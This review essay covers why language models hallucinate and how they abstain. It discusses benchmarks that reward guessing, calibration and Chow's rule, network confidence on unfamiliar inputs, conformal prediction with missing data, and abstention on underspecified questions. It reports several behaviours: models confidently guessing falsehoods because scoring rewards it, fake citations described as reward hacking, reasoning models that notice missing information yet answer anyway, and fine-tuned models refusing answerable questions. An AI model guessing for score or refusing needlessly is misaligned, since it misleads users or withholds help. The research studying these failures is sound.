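Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep confidently stating falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues show that if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday therefore has a higher expected score if it names a date, although it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it less credit than a fair answer with factual errors.

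Scoring is the second part of their explanation. The first is that a model trained to imitate text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that its rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers who select models by accuracy have little reason to do this.

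Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want to change the established tests rather than add a separate test of honesty, which they expect would have little influence beside the many tests that reward guessing. Stating the penalty also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often abstains may score higher under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another, whereas a model given the penalty can adjust when it answers.

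### Does stating the penalty work?

The later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a simple remedy for false answers. Under the remedy, the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

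When the question didn't mention scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The experiment's design partly accounts for this result, because at a penalty of zero Kalai and colleagues replaced the remedy with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

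The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the option to abstain affected the models far more than the threshold did. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, also found that an explicit option to abstain made abstention safer on medical multiple-choice questions, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped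 little.

Moon's models did no better when they didn't have to judge their own confidence. Moon gave them a proposed answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The *Nature* experiment suggests that larger models may do better, but the models Wang and colleagues tested, several much larger than Moon's, barely changed their behavior even when told to use their confidence to decide.

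Other objections concern the explanation itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but run no experiment to separate their effects. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models often lack the information to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, even in their internal states. If so, a penalty can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing which questions to abstain on. Moon's experiment with given probabilities suggests that this lack of information is not the whole problem, at least for small models.

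Training with penalties creates further problems. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty teaches a fixed level of caution. It proposes a way to teach models to follow thresholds stated in the prompt, which an earlier method had failed to do. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that training can collapse when abstaining is one of the rewarded actions. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question. If the model abstains on every attempt, they all score zero, and the comparison gives no signal for changing its behavior.

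A test can avoid choosing a penalty by asking for a confidence p and averaging over all thresholds. Put the score on a scale where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, which gives the same threshold t as before. The system answers when t is below p. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average over all t from 0 to 1 is

py + (1 − p²)/2 = ½ + ½[y − (p − y)²]

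The last term is the Brier score, so a model scores best by reporting its true probability of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the expression in square brackets as a training reward. The separate y rewards correct answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

### Risk and coverage

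Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a system that may abstain, because it doesn't distinguish errors from abstentions. A *risk–coverage curve* plots the share of answers that are wrong (*risk*) against the share of cases the system answers (*coverage*). Each point shows the risk at a given coverage when the system answers the cases it is most confident about and abstains on the rest.

| Coverage | Risk if the program uses the test | Risk if it knows only the prior |
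|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 82% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 91% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

At full coverage the two programs are equally accurate, because half of the patients with positive results are healthy. The benefit of the test appears only if the program may abstain. The curve also gives the average score at any penalty:

score = coverage × [1 − (1 + k) × risk]

At a penalty of 4, this is 0.77 at 82% coverage and 0.50 at full coverage, as before.

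Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on factual questions. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong 20.8%, because it abstained on most questions. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it scores lower than GPT-5-mini if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.08. When both models were instructed always to answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% to 20.2%).

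The area under such a curve summarizes how well confidence ranks a system's answers. Wang and colleagues use a version that averages accuracy as the system discards its least confident answers step by step. This average would be 0.98 for the program with the test and 0.90 for the one without. On the HLE questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.53. Its overall accuracy seems to have been near 39%, so its confidence helped identify its right answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.05, which was no better than discarding answers at random.

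A program with a good curve can still make bad decisions, because the curve depends only on how the program's confidence ranks the cases. If the program reported 60% confidence after a negative test and 55% after a positive one, its curve would be the same, but at a penalty of 4 it would abstain on everyone.

### What the rule needs

Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability for each candidate answer. A program that fills in every missing test as negative gives untested patients a 98.8% probability of being healthy. With a penalty of 19, the program would answer when it should abstain and lose an average of one point per patient.

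*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. This is too strict for a single decision, where the estimated probability only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, with a threshold of 80% it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. But if the penalty varies from case to case, the probabilities have to be accurate over a wider range.

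Recalibration can help, but it may not carry over to new questions. Moon applied a threshold to each model's recalibrated probability that its answer was true, rather than letting the model decide whether to answer. This clearly beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50% when the recalibration used the test questions themselves. But when the recalibration and the test used different sets of trivia questions, the method did worse than the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 75%.

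The threshold also depends on what happens after an abstention. If abstaining is worth a instead of zero, the threshold becomes (k + a)/(1 + k). Suppose the penalty k is 4 and an abstention sends the patient to a specialist who is always right, but the referral subtracts 0.4 from the score. Then a is 0.6, the threshold rises to 92%, and the program should refer untested patients instead of telling them they are healthy. If an abstention instead causes a harmful delay worth −0.5, the threshold falls to 70%. The value of abstaining can also differ between patients, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the penalty for abstaining depends on the case.

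When every patient at the clinic is tested and the penalty is 4, the program abstains on 180 of every 1,000 patients, including 90 of the 100 who are sick. It never tells anyone that they are sick. If nobody follows up on the abstentions, the program's low error rate is of little use to the people who most need a diagnosis.

### The costs of abstention

A system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, but then it helps nobody. At a penalty of 19, the clinic's program would decline to diagnose any untested patient, although 900 in 1,000 are healthy. It could be more helpful by reporting the 10% probability of disease without committing to a diagnosis. Wen and colleagues call a mixture of answering and declining *partial abstention*.

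Training can also make a model too cautious. Wen and colleagues describe studies in which fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) taught language models to abstain but also made them refuse more questions they could have answered. Training on preferences between pairs of replies sometimes reduced this problem, but it can make the problem worse if the preferences favor refusals.

The same threshold can affect groups of patients differently. Suppose two groups have the same rate of disease, but doctors test 80% of patients in the first and 40% in the second, for reasons unrelated to their health. At a penalty of 19, the system answers only for patients with a negative result, who make up 66% of the first group and 33% of the second. The answers are equally accurate in both groups, so auditors who check only errors would miss the difference.

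Lowering the penalty to 4 replaces this gap with a gap in error rates. The program now also tells untested patients that they are healthy, so it answers 86% of the first group and 93% of the second. But 3.3% of its answers are wrong in the first group and 6.9% in the second. Testing both groups at the same rate would close both gaps, whereas changing the threshold only determines whether the second group gets fewer answers or less accurate ones.

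## What do neural networks report on missing or unfamiliar inputs?

A rule for abstaining works only if a network's confidence falls when its input is unreliable. Common networks can provably become almost 100% confident on inputs far from their training data. In some experiments, however, predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift back towards the average answer. The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input, so they need not conflict.

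### Confidence that grows without limit

Many neural networks pass each weighted sum through a function called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The network is linear within each of a finite number of convex regions, and the growing input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others grows without limit, and softmax turns it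 into a probability near 100%. The result assumes that no two answers have identical weights in that final region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Suppose the clinic's test gave a number, usually between 0 and 10, and a network had learned that

log odds of disease = −4.39 + 0.439 × reading

A reading of 0 then gives a 1.2% probability of disease, 5 gives 10%, and 10 gives 50%. If a clerk types 50 instead of 5, the predicted odds of disease become about 43 million to 1. No patient in the training data had a reading of 50, but the formula continues in a straight line to that value.

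A common way to recalibrate a network is to divide all its logits by a constant. This doesn't solve the problem, because a gap between logits that grows without limit will still grow without limit after the division. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object. Most of the resulting inputs had pixels brighter than the maximum, so they were no longer valid images. But after the researchers moved the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on about 99% or more of the images.

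A *radial basis function* network behaves differently. It compares an input with stored training examples, and each example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so softmax gives every answer nearly the same probability. In the clinic example, each answer would get about 50%.

### Drifting back to the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with many inputs. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to approach the *optimal constant solution*, which is the best single answer for a network that can't see its input at all. This answer depends on the penalty used in training:

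| Training penalty | What the network predicts | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | The class frequencies in the training data |
| Squared error | A number, such as an expected reward | The average in the training data |
| Log score for a normal distribution | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of all the training outcomes |

For a network that predicts disease from the clinic's records, the best constant answer is 10%.

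The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of customer reviews. Some of the new images had added noise or blur. Others were sketches of objects that appeared only in photographs during training, or skin images from patients in other countries. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant answer. This pattern appeared with all three penalties and with different types of network.

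Networks that predicted a mean and a spread reported a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs, so a general shrinking of the network's outputs doesn't fully explain the results. The evidence from the customer reviews is weaker because the researchers made the new reviews less familiar by keeping only those that the network had misclassified, and a network is often less confident about its mistakes anyway.

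### Why predictions drift

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by its weights and then adds its biases. Kang and colleagues explain the drift in four steps:

1. Training inputs produce signals that point in a small number of directions, and the weights come to respond mainly to those directions.
2. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that points partly in other directions, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result. The loss builds up from layer to layer.
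3. In the last layers, little of the signal remains, and the output depends mostly on the biases.
4. The biases alone produce something close to the best constant answer.

The researchers checked the last step by replacing the signal in a late layer with zero, and the output was close to the best constant answer. For the clinic's ordinary yes-or-no test, if an unfamiliar input produced no signal, only the starting log odds of −2.2 would remain, and the network would report 10%.

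A proof for a simplified network with two possible answers and a single bias in its last layer shows that the bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the answers. The bias matches the class frequencies if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

The drift has exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, produced larger internal signals than ordinary images and moved predictions further from the constant answer. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant answer, but adding random specks moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken the rough texture for wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar feature is more dangerous when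 it resembles something the network has learned to use. Kang and colleagues don't yet know how to predict when the drift will occur.

### Making abstention the default

A developer can try to choose the training penalty so that the best constant answer is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes is right 10% of the time, so the average reward for naming any one of them is

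0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average reward for abstaining is 0, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will abstain more often as its inputs become less familiar. This happened on all four datasets in the experiment, and the networks increasingly outscored standard classifiers.

But the comparison favors the new method, because the standard classifiers always named the most probable class. Under Chow's rule, a penalty of 4 means abstaining whenever the best answer is less than 80% probable. A standard classifier whose predictions had drifted to 10% for every class would also abstain under this rule. The researchers included a classifier with such a threshold as an upper limit, but they recalibrated it on the unfamiliar images, which a developer usually can't do in advance.

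The method also depends on how common the classes are. When the penalty at the clinic is 4, answering "healthy" from the prior alone scores better than abstaining. A network that learned rewards from the clinic's patients would therefore drift towards telling people with unreadable records that they are healthy. With a penalty of 19, it would drift towards abstaining.

### How both results can hold

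In the experiments, the signal from a strange input becomes small compared with the network's biases, whereas in the theorem it becomes so large that the biases no longer matter. For example, if the biases contribute −2.2 to the log odds of disease and a strange input adds only 0.05, the network reports about a 10% chance of disease. If the input is multiplied by 1,000 and the network responds in proportion, the signal adds 50 to the log odds, and the network reports disease with near certainty.

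Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because images have a maximum brightness and can't be scaled up forever. A number in a table may have no such limit, and a typing error or a change of units can make it a thousand times too large. Limiting each input to the range in the training data prevents runaway confidence, but it doesn't recover the right value. The clinic's mistyped reading of 50 would become 10, and the network would report 50% instead of the correct 10%.

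Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images, which fits neither extreme. The table shows the average confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with extra training on noise.

| Images | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other kinds of object | 76% | 76% |
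| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

The ordinary network was less confident about house numbers than about familiar images, but its confidence stayed far above the 10% it would have shown if it had fallen back completely on the class frequencies. It was also more confident about random noise than about photographs of other objects, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift toward those frequencies as inputs become stranger. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of new CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

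The extra training used noise images, each altered slightly to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, and rewarded the network for giving all ten classes equal probability. It barely changed accuracy. Afterward, the same kind of threshold would have accepted only 12% of the house numbers but still 71% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, within half a percentage point of the earlier figure. Training on noise therefore helps with some unfamiliar images but doesn't teach a network to recognize unfamiliar images in general.

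The two studies also used different kinds of new images. Most of the images in Kang and colleagues' experiments showed familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, so the network could still give the right answer. The other study used house numbers, which are not among CIFAR-10's ten classes, so every answer the network could give was wrong.

### Whose base rate?

A network that returns to its class frequencies behaves somewhat like a Bayesian who has received no evidence. But the frequencies come from the place where the network was trained. Suppose a hospital trains a network on patients of whom 40% are sick, and the clinic then uses it. For a patient whose record tells the network nothing, the candidate reports are:

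| Method | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Return to the training frequencies | 40% |
| Bayesian prior for the clinic | 10% |
| Maximum entropy, knowing nothing about the clinic | 50% |
| Maximum entropy, knowing the clinic's base rate | 10% |

If the test is equally accurate in both places, the clinic can correct the network's probabilities by dividing their odds by 6, because the prior odds are 2 to 3 at the hospital and 1 to 9 at the clinic. This turns the 40% into 10%, and the 86% that the network would report after a positive test into 50%. To do this, the clinic needs to know the hospital's base rate and any extra weight the network's developers gave to sick patients in training.

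Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't show whether a classifier returns to its training frequencies or to maximum entropy. The dataset's ten classes are equally common, so both would give each class 10%. Networks that predict rewards or ages provide better evidence, because their best constant answers come from averages in the training data.

A Bayesian would also keep any evidence that is still usable. In an earlier example, a symptom alone raised a patient's probability of disease to 40%, and an unreadable test should leave it at 40%. But if the strange value weakened the network's whole internal signal, the network could lose the evidence from the symptom too and report 10%. Kang and colleagues measured the signal from the whole input, so their results don't show how often a network would make this mistake on tabular data.

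### When a blank looks like a measurement

If a program fills in a missing value with zero or an average, a neural network can't distinguish that number from a real measurement. On the clinic's numerical test, a reading of 0 suggests that the patient doesn't have the disease, so filling in 0 for an untested patient would give them a 1.2% probability of disease.

The effect of a zero depends on how the program codes the inputs. If it codes a positive result of the yes-or-no test as 1 and a negative one as 0, a zero in a blank field is the same as a negative result. If it codes them as 1 and −1, a zero is halfway between the two, so it adds nothing to the starting log odds and the network reports 10%. That is correct only because the test is equally good at recognizing sick and healthy patients. In other fields, a zero may be impossible. For example, no living patient has a blood pressure of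 zero, so the network may treat the record as an extreme case.

A *missingness indicator* is an extra input that equals 1 if a value is missing and 0 otherwise. In the numerical example, the network can learn a weight for the indicator that corrects for the zero:

| Share of untested patients who are sick | Weight of the indicator | Log odds for an untested patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 1.1 | −3.3 |
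| 10% | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| 25% | 3.3 | −1.1 |

Training can therefore produce the right answer whatever the reasons for the gaps, as long as those reasons don't change. If every training record is complete, the network learns nothing about the indicator. Developers can hide some values at random during training, but the network then learns what random gaps imply, and the doctors may not skip tests at random.

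An indicator that only adds a constant isn't always enough. If a test result is missing, the network may need to give more weight to a symptom that usually accompanies a positive result. Hidden layers can learn such adjustments, but each pattern of missing inputs may require a different one.

A simple indicator also can't express partial information. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, propose a method for tables in which each value can come with a confidence between 0 and 1. The network has a learned code for "not observed" in each column, and the program mixes it with the code for the supplied value:

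code = confidence × code for the value + (1 − confidence) × code for "not observed"

If the confidence is 0, the supplied value makes no difference, so a wild guess and a blank field produce the same input. If the confidence is 1, the network receives the value as usual. For numbers, the recommended confidence is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the true value's code before anyone supplies a value, and σ² is the variance of the error in the supplied code. When the two variances are equal, the confidence is 0.5. If the distributions are normal and the average code represents "not observed", mixing the supplied code with the "not observed" code in this proportion gives exactly the Bayesian posterior mean. In practice, the network learns its own code for "not observed", so Leng and colleagues offer the Bayesian result as a motivation rather than a guarantee.

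For categories, they describe a source that gives the true category with a probability equal to the confidence and otherwise picks one at random according to the base rates. Suppose a nurse is 70% sure that a faint test strip is positive. Since the base rate of positive strips is 18%, this corresponds to a confidence of about 0.63. This method avoids presenting a guess as a laboratory result, but someone still has to supply a sensible confidence.

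Leng and colleagues use a separate code for fields that don't apply to a record. In a table of customers, for example, "time since previous contact" has no value for someone the company has never contacted. Estimating one would make no sense, and the lack of a value is itself information about the customer.

### Intervals with a guarantee

A network's own confidence may be wrong, so some researchers add a statistical guarantee to its predictions. *Conformal prediction* does this by measuring the network's errors on cases kept out of training. Suppose a network predicts a number for each patient, and its developers test it on 99 patients it wasn't trained on. If the 90th smallest error is 12, they report each new prediction as a range, plus or minus 12.

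If the new patient comes from the same population, the network's error for them is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true value. This holds even if the network is bad, but its ranges will then be wide.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. At the clinic, where 90% of patients are healthy, a program that labels every patient "healthy" meets a 90% target but is wrong about every sick patient.

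*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proved that conformal prediction's guarantee of average coverage still holds when missing values are filled in. It holds whatever the reasons the values are missing, provided that the program fills them in the same way for every record and new patients resemble those used for calibration. But coverage can still differ widely between patients with different values missing.

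For example, suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for complete records and 2 for the 20% of records that lack an important input. A range of 2 on either side of the prediction contains the true value for 95% of the complete records and 68% of the incomplete ones, or 90% of all records. Using 1.64 on either side for complete records and 3.29 for incomplete ones would contain the true value for 90% of each group, and the ranges would be slightly narrower on average.

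In simulations, Zaffran and colleagues gave their networks indicators of which values were missing, but the predicted ranges still hardly widened as more values went missing. Coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value, therefore fell. However, when they predicted blood platelet levels for severely injured patients from seven inputs, standard conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target on average but fell short for patients with complete records.

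### Repairing the worst patterns

The 2023 paper corrects this by checking the network on records with the same gaps as the new patient's. If the new patient has no blood pressure reading, the program hides the blood pressure in the records it uses for the check. An exact version uses only records with no other gaps, which may leave too few. A nested version keeps all the records, but its ranges tend to be too wide. On the trauma data, both versions brought coverage closer to 90% for each pattern of gaps and narrowed the ranges on average.

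The proofs require the gaps to be unrelated to the inputs and to add no information about the outcome. Zaffran and colleagues (2024) show that neither assumption alone is enough to guarantee useful ranges for rare patterns. They also tested a version between the exact and nested ones, which kept its coverage in 16 simulated settings where the gaps depended on the inputs. It could fail when the gaps contained information about the outcome that the inputs did not, as when doctors skip a test because of an impression they don't record.

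In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated data with ten inputs, filled in the missing values and applied standard conformal prediction with a 90% target. Average coverage was 90.6%, but coverage was below 90% for more than 100 of the 1,024 missingness patterns and only 61.8% for the worst.

Their repair fills in the missing values in the checking records, then hides the values that the new patient is missing. Because filled-in values differ from real ones, it also gives more weight to records that resemble real data with the same values missing. When half of all values were missing at random, its ranges were about 30% narrower than the nested method's. Most of the improvement in coverage seems to come from matching the new patient's gaps, since coverage for the worst pattern of missing values was already about 89% without the weights.

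The paper proves a guarantee for every pattern of missing inputs, whatever the reasons for the gaps. The proof assumes that the correct weights are known, so it is consistent with the earlier impossibility result. In practice, the program has to estimate the weights, and it has few examples of rare patterns to estimate them from. In a simulation with 100 inputs, one version of the method had an average coverage of about 88%, just below its target, while another had about 91%.

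In *Beyond Imputation*, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) use decision trees, which can group records with missing values without filling them in. Their method combines the trees' outputs with missingness indicators to learn how wide each range should be. To test whether the trees mattered, they replaced them with imputed values and kept the indicators. In a simulation with gaps at random, coverage was then 86.1% against a 90% target, and 62 of 64 missingness patterns fell short. In a harder simulation, where the inputs followed a different distribution for each pattern, coverage was 84.8% with imputed values and 91.5% with trees. Knowing which values are missing therefore isn't always enough to set the right width.

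For each input, the method can also guarantee at least 90% coverage among all the cases in which that input is missing. This guarantee is more modest, but it holds whatever the reasons inputs are missing. With 20 inputs, it means 20 guarantees instead of more than a million, although coverage can still be poor for some combinations of missing inputs. In a test on intensive care records with 300 inputs, the combinations with coverage below 85% had rarely appeared in the checking data.

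### Missing cameras and scans

Sometimes a whole source of data is missing, such as when a camera has failed or a hospital never made a scan. This removes thousands of inputs at once but creates far fewer missingness patterns than scattered gaps do. A system with a camera, a microphone and a temperature sensor has only seven patterns in which at least one source still works, so its developers may be able to check each pattern separately. For each pattern, a 90% conformal range needs at least nine checking cases, and with exactly nine it has to be as wide as the largest error among them.

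A neural network may still treat a blank input as a measurement. If the system replaces a missing camera image with a black one, the network may treat that image as a picture of a dark room. An indicator of whether each source is present can prevent this if training includes cases with that source missing. Developers can create such cases by switching off sources at random, which also makes the network less likely to rely entirely on one source. But real failures may not be random. If a camera tends to fail in heavy rain, its absence is evidence about the weather, and a network trained only on random failures won't have learned to use that evidence.

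## Do language models notice that information is missing?

A missing test result leaves an empty field in a table of patient records, but it usually leaves no visible gap in a written question. If a user describes a patient's symptoms without mentioning a test, a language model has to use its knowledge of medicine to work out that a result is missing and whether it matters.

### Three ways to measure confidence

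A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and softmax gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can get a confidence score by combining the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. They often use the geometric mean, so that long answers don't score badly just for being long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the score is the square root of that, 0.6.

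Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Or they can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers name the same disease, the score is 70%.

Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and stated confidence can all mislead. A model that is sure of its diagnosis may still split its token probabilities between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A model that makes the same mistake every time gives answers that agree perfectly. The confidence a model states is also generated text, and may have little to do with how the model chose its answer.

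Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the token score for the same answer also depends heavily on the prompt. They collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions, using a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They then recalculated each answer's token score with different text in front of it. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the average was below the model's actual accuracy in 18 after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

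The prompt also changed which answers scored highest. A common measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores. The token scores' AUROC rose from 0.57 after the bare question to 0.76 after the original prompt, while the stated confidence stayed fixed, with an AUROC of 0.70. Stated confidence could therefore appear better or worse than token scores, depending on the prompt. This reversal was statistically clear in 8 of the 20 combinations.

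Most of the change came from an instruction to reply with only a short guess, even if the prompt didn't mention confidence. A chat model might normally answer a bare question in a full sentence, so it would assign a low probability to starting with a short answer even when it is confident in that answer. A threshold for abstaining that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

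### Questions without a definite answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds:

| Kind of question | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail wouldn't help | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? |
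| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why does the Moon produce its own light? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last week's election? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is it better to live in a city? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg? |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several meanings | How big is Georgia? |

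An underspecified context is the closest of these to a missing test result. The researchers created more such questions by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its classifications matched human labels on about 88% of a sample. The definition of abstention was broad, so a reply such as "probably healthy, but I can't be sure without a test" would count because it expresses uncertainty.

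The models abstained almost every time on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on MediQ, a set of medical cases. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. The models did better when their instructions described when to abstain.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. *Reasoning models* write out their working before they give a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the extra training had made the models more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. A likely cause is that this training rewards right answers to solvable problems, which doesn't teach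 the model to abstain.

Two pairs of models are limited evidence, and all the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. But in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across six families of models, including some newer ones. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even with a warning in the prompt that information might be missing. On average, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering.

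All the reasoning models also did worse than the 83 people whose answers Tsvilodub and colleagues analyzed. The comparison may slightly favor the people, because they saw examples of both kinds of question beforehand and only had to choose between the labels "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to write an abstention in their own words.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

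Suppose a model is asked how many slices of a pizza are left after Jenny gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The question can't be answered without knowing how many slices there were at the start. A reasoning model may write that this number is missing, then assume there were 12 slices and answer "3".

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as an example and studies the failure in detail. It reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions. The paper uses "frontier" loosely, because the lowest figure matches that of a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

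Gu and colleagues had another language model judge whether the models' reasoning identified the missing information. The DeepSeek model identified the problem in 45.3% of the questions and abstained on 18.6%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters identified it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Each model therefore abstained on only about 40% of the questions where its reasoning had identified the problem.

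The models more often failed to notice that information was missing than noticed and answered anyway. The DeepSeek model gave an unsupported answer to 81.4% of the questions, and in about two thirds of those cases its reasoning showed no sign that anything was missing. For the Qwen3 model, the share was about 60%. Even if both models had abstained whenever they noticed a gap, they would still have answered about half of the questions they shouldn't have.

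When reasoning models do notice that information is missing, they tend to notice early. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that this took at most about the first quarter of the reasoning, so the models generated most of the text after they had enough information to stop.

### Signals inside the model

A model's written reasoning may not reflect everything in its internal state. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as they worked on mathematics problems, some of them unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the models' internal signals whether a problem had a solution. The classifiers became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time.

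This is good evidence that the model's internal state contains information about whether a problem is solvable, but weaker evidence that the model detects an unsolvable problem before its text mentions it. By the end of the reasoning, the text often includes remarks about missing information, and the classifier may partly be detecting those. A classifier can also pick up a signal that the model hardly uses.

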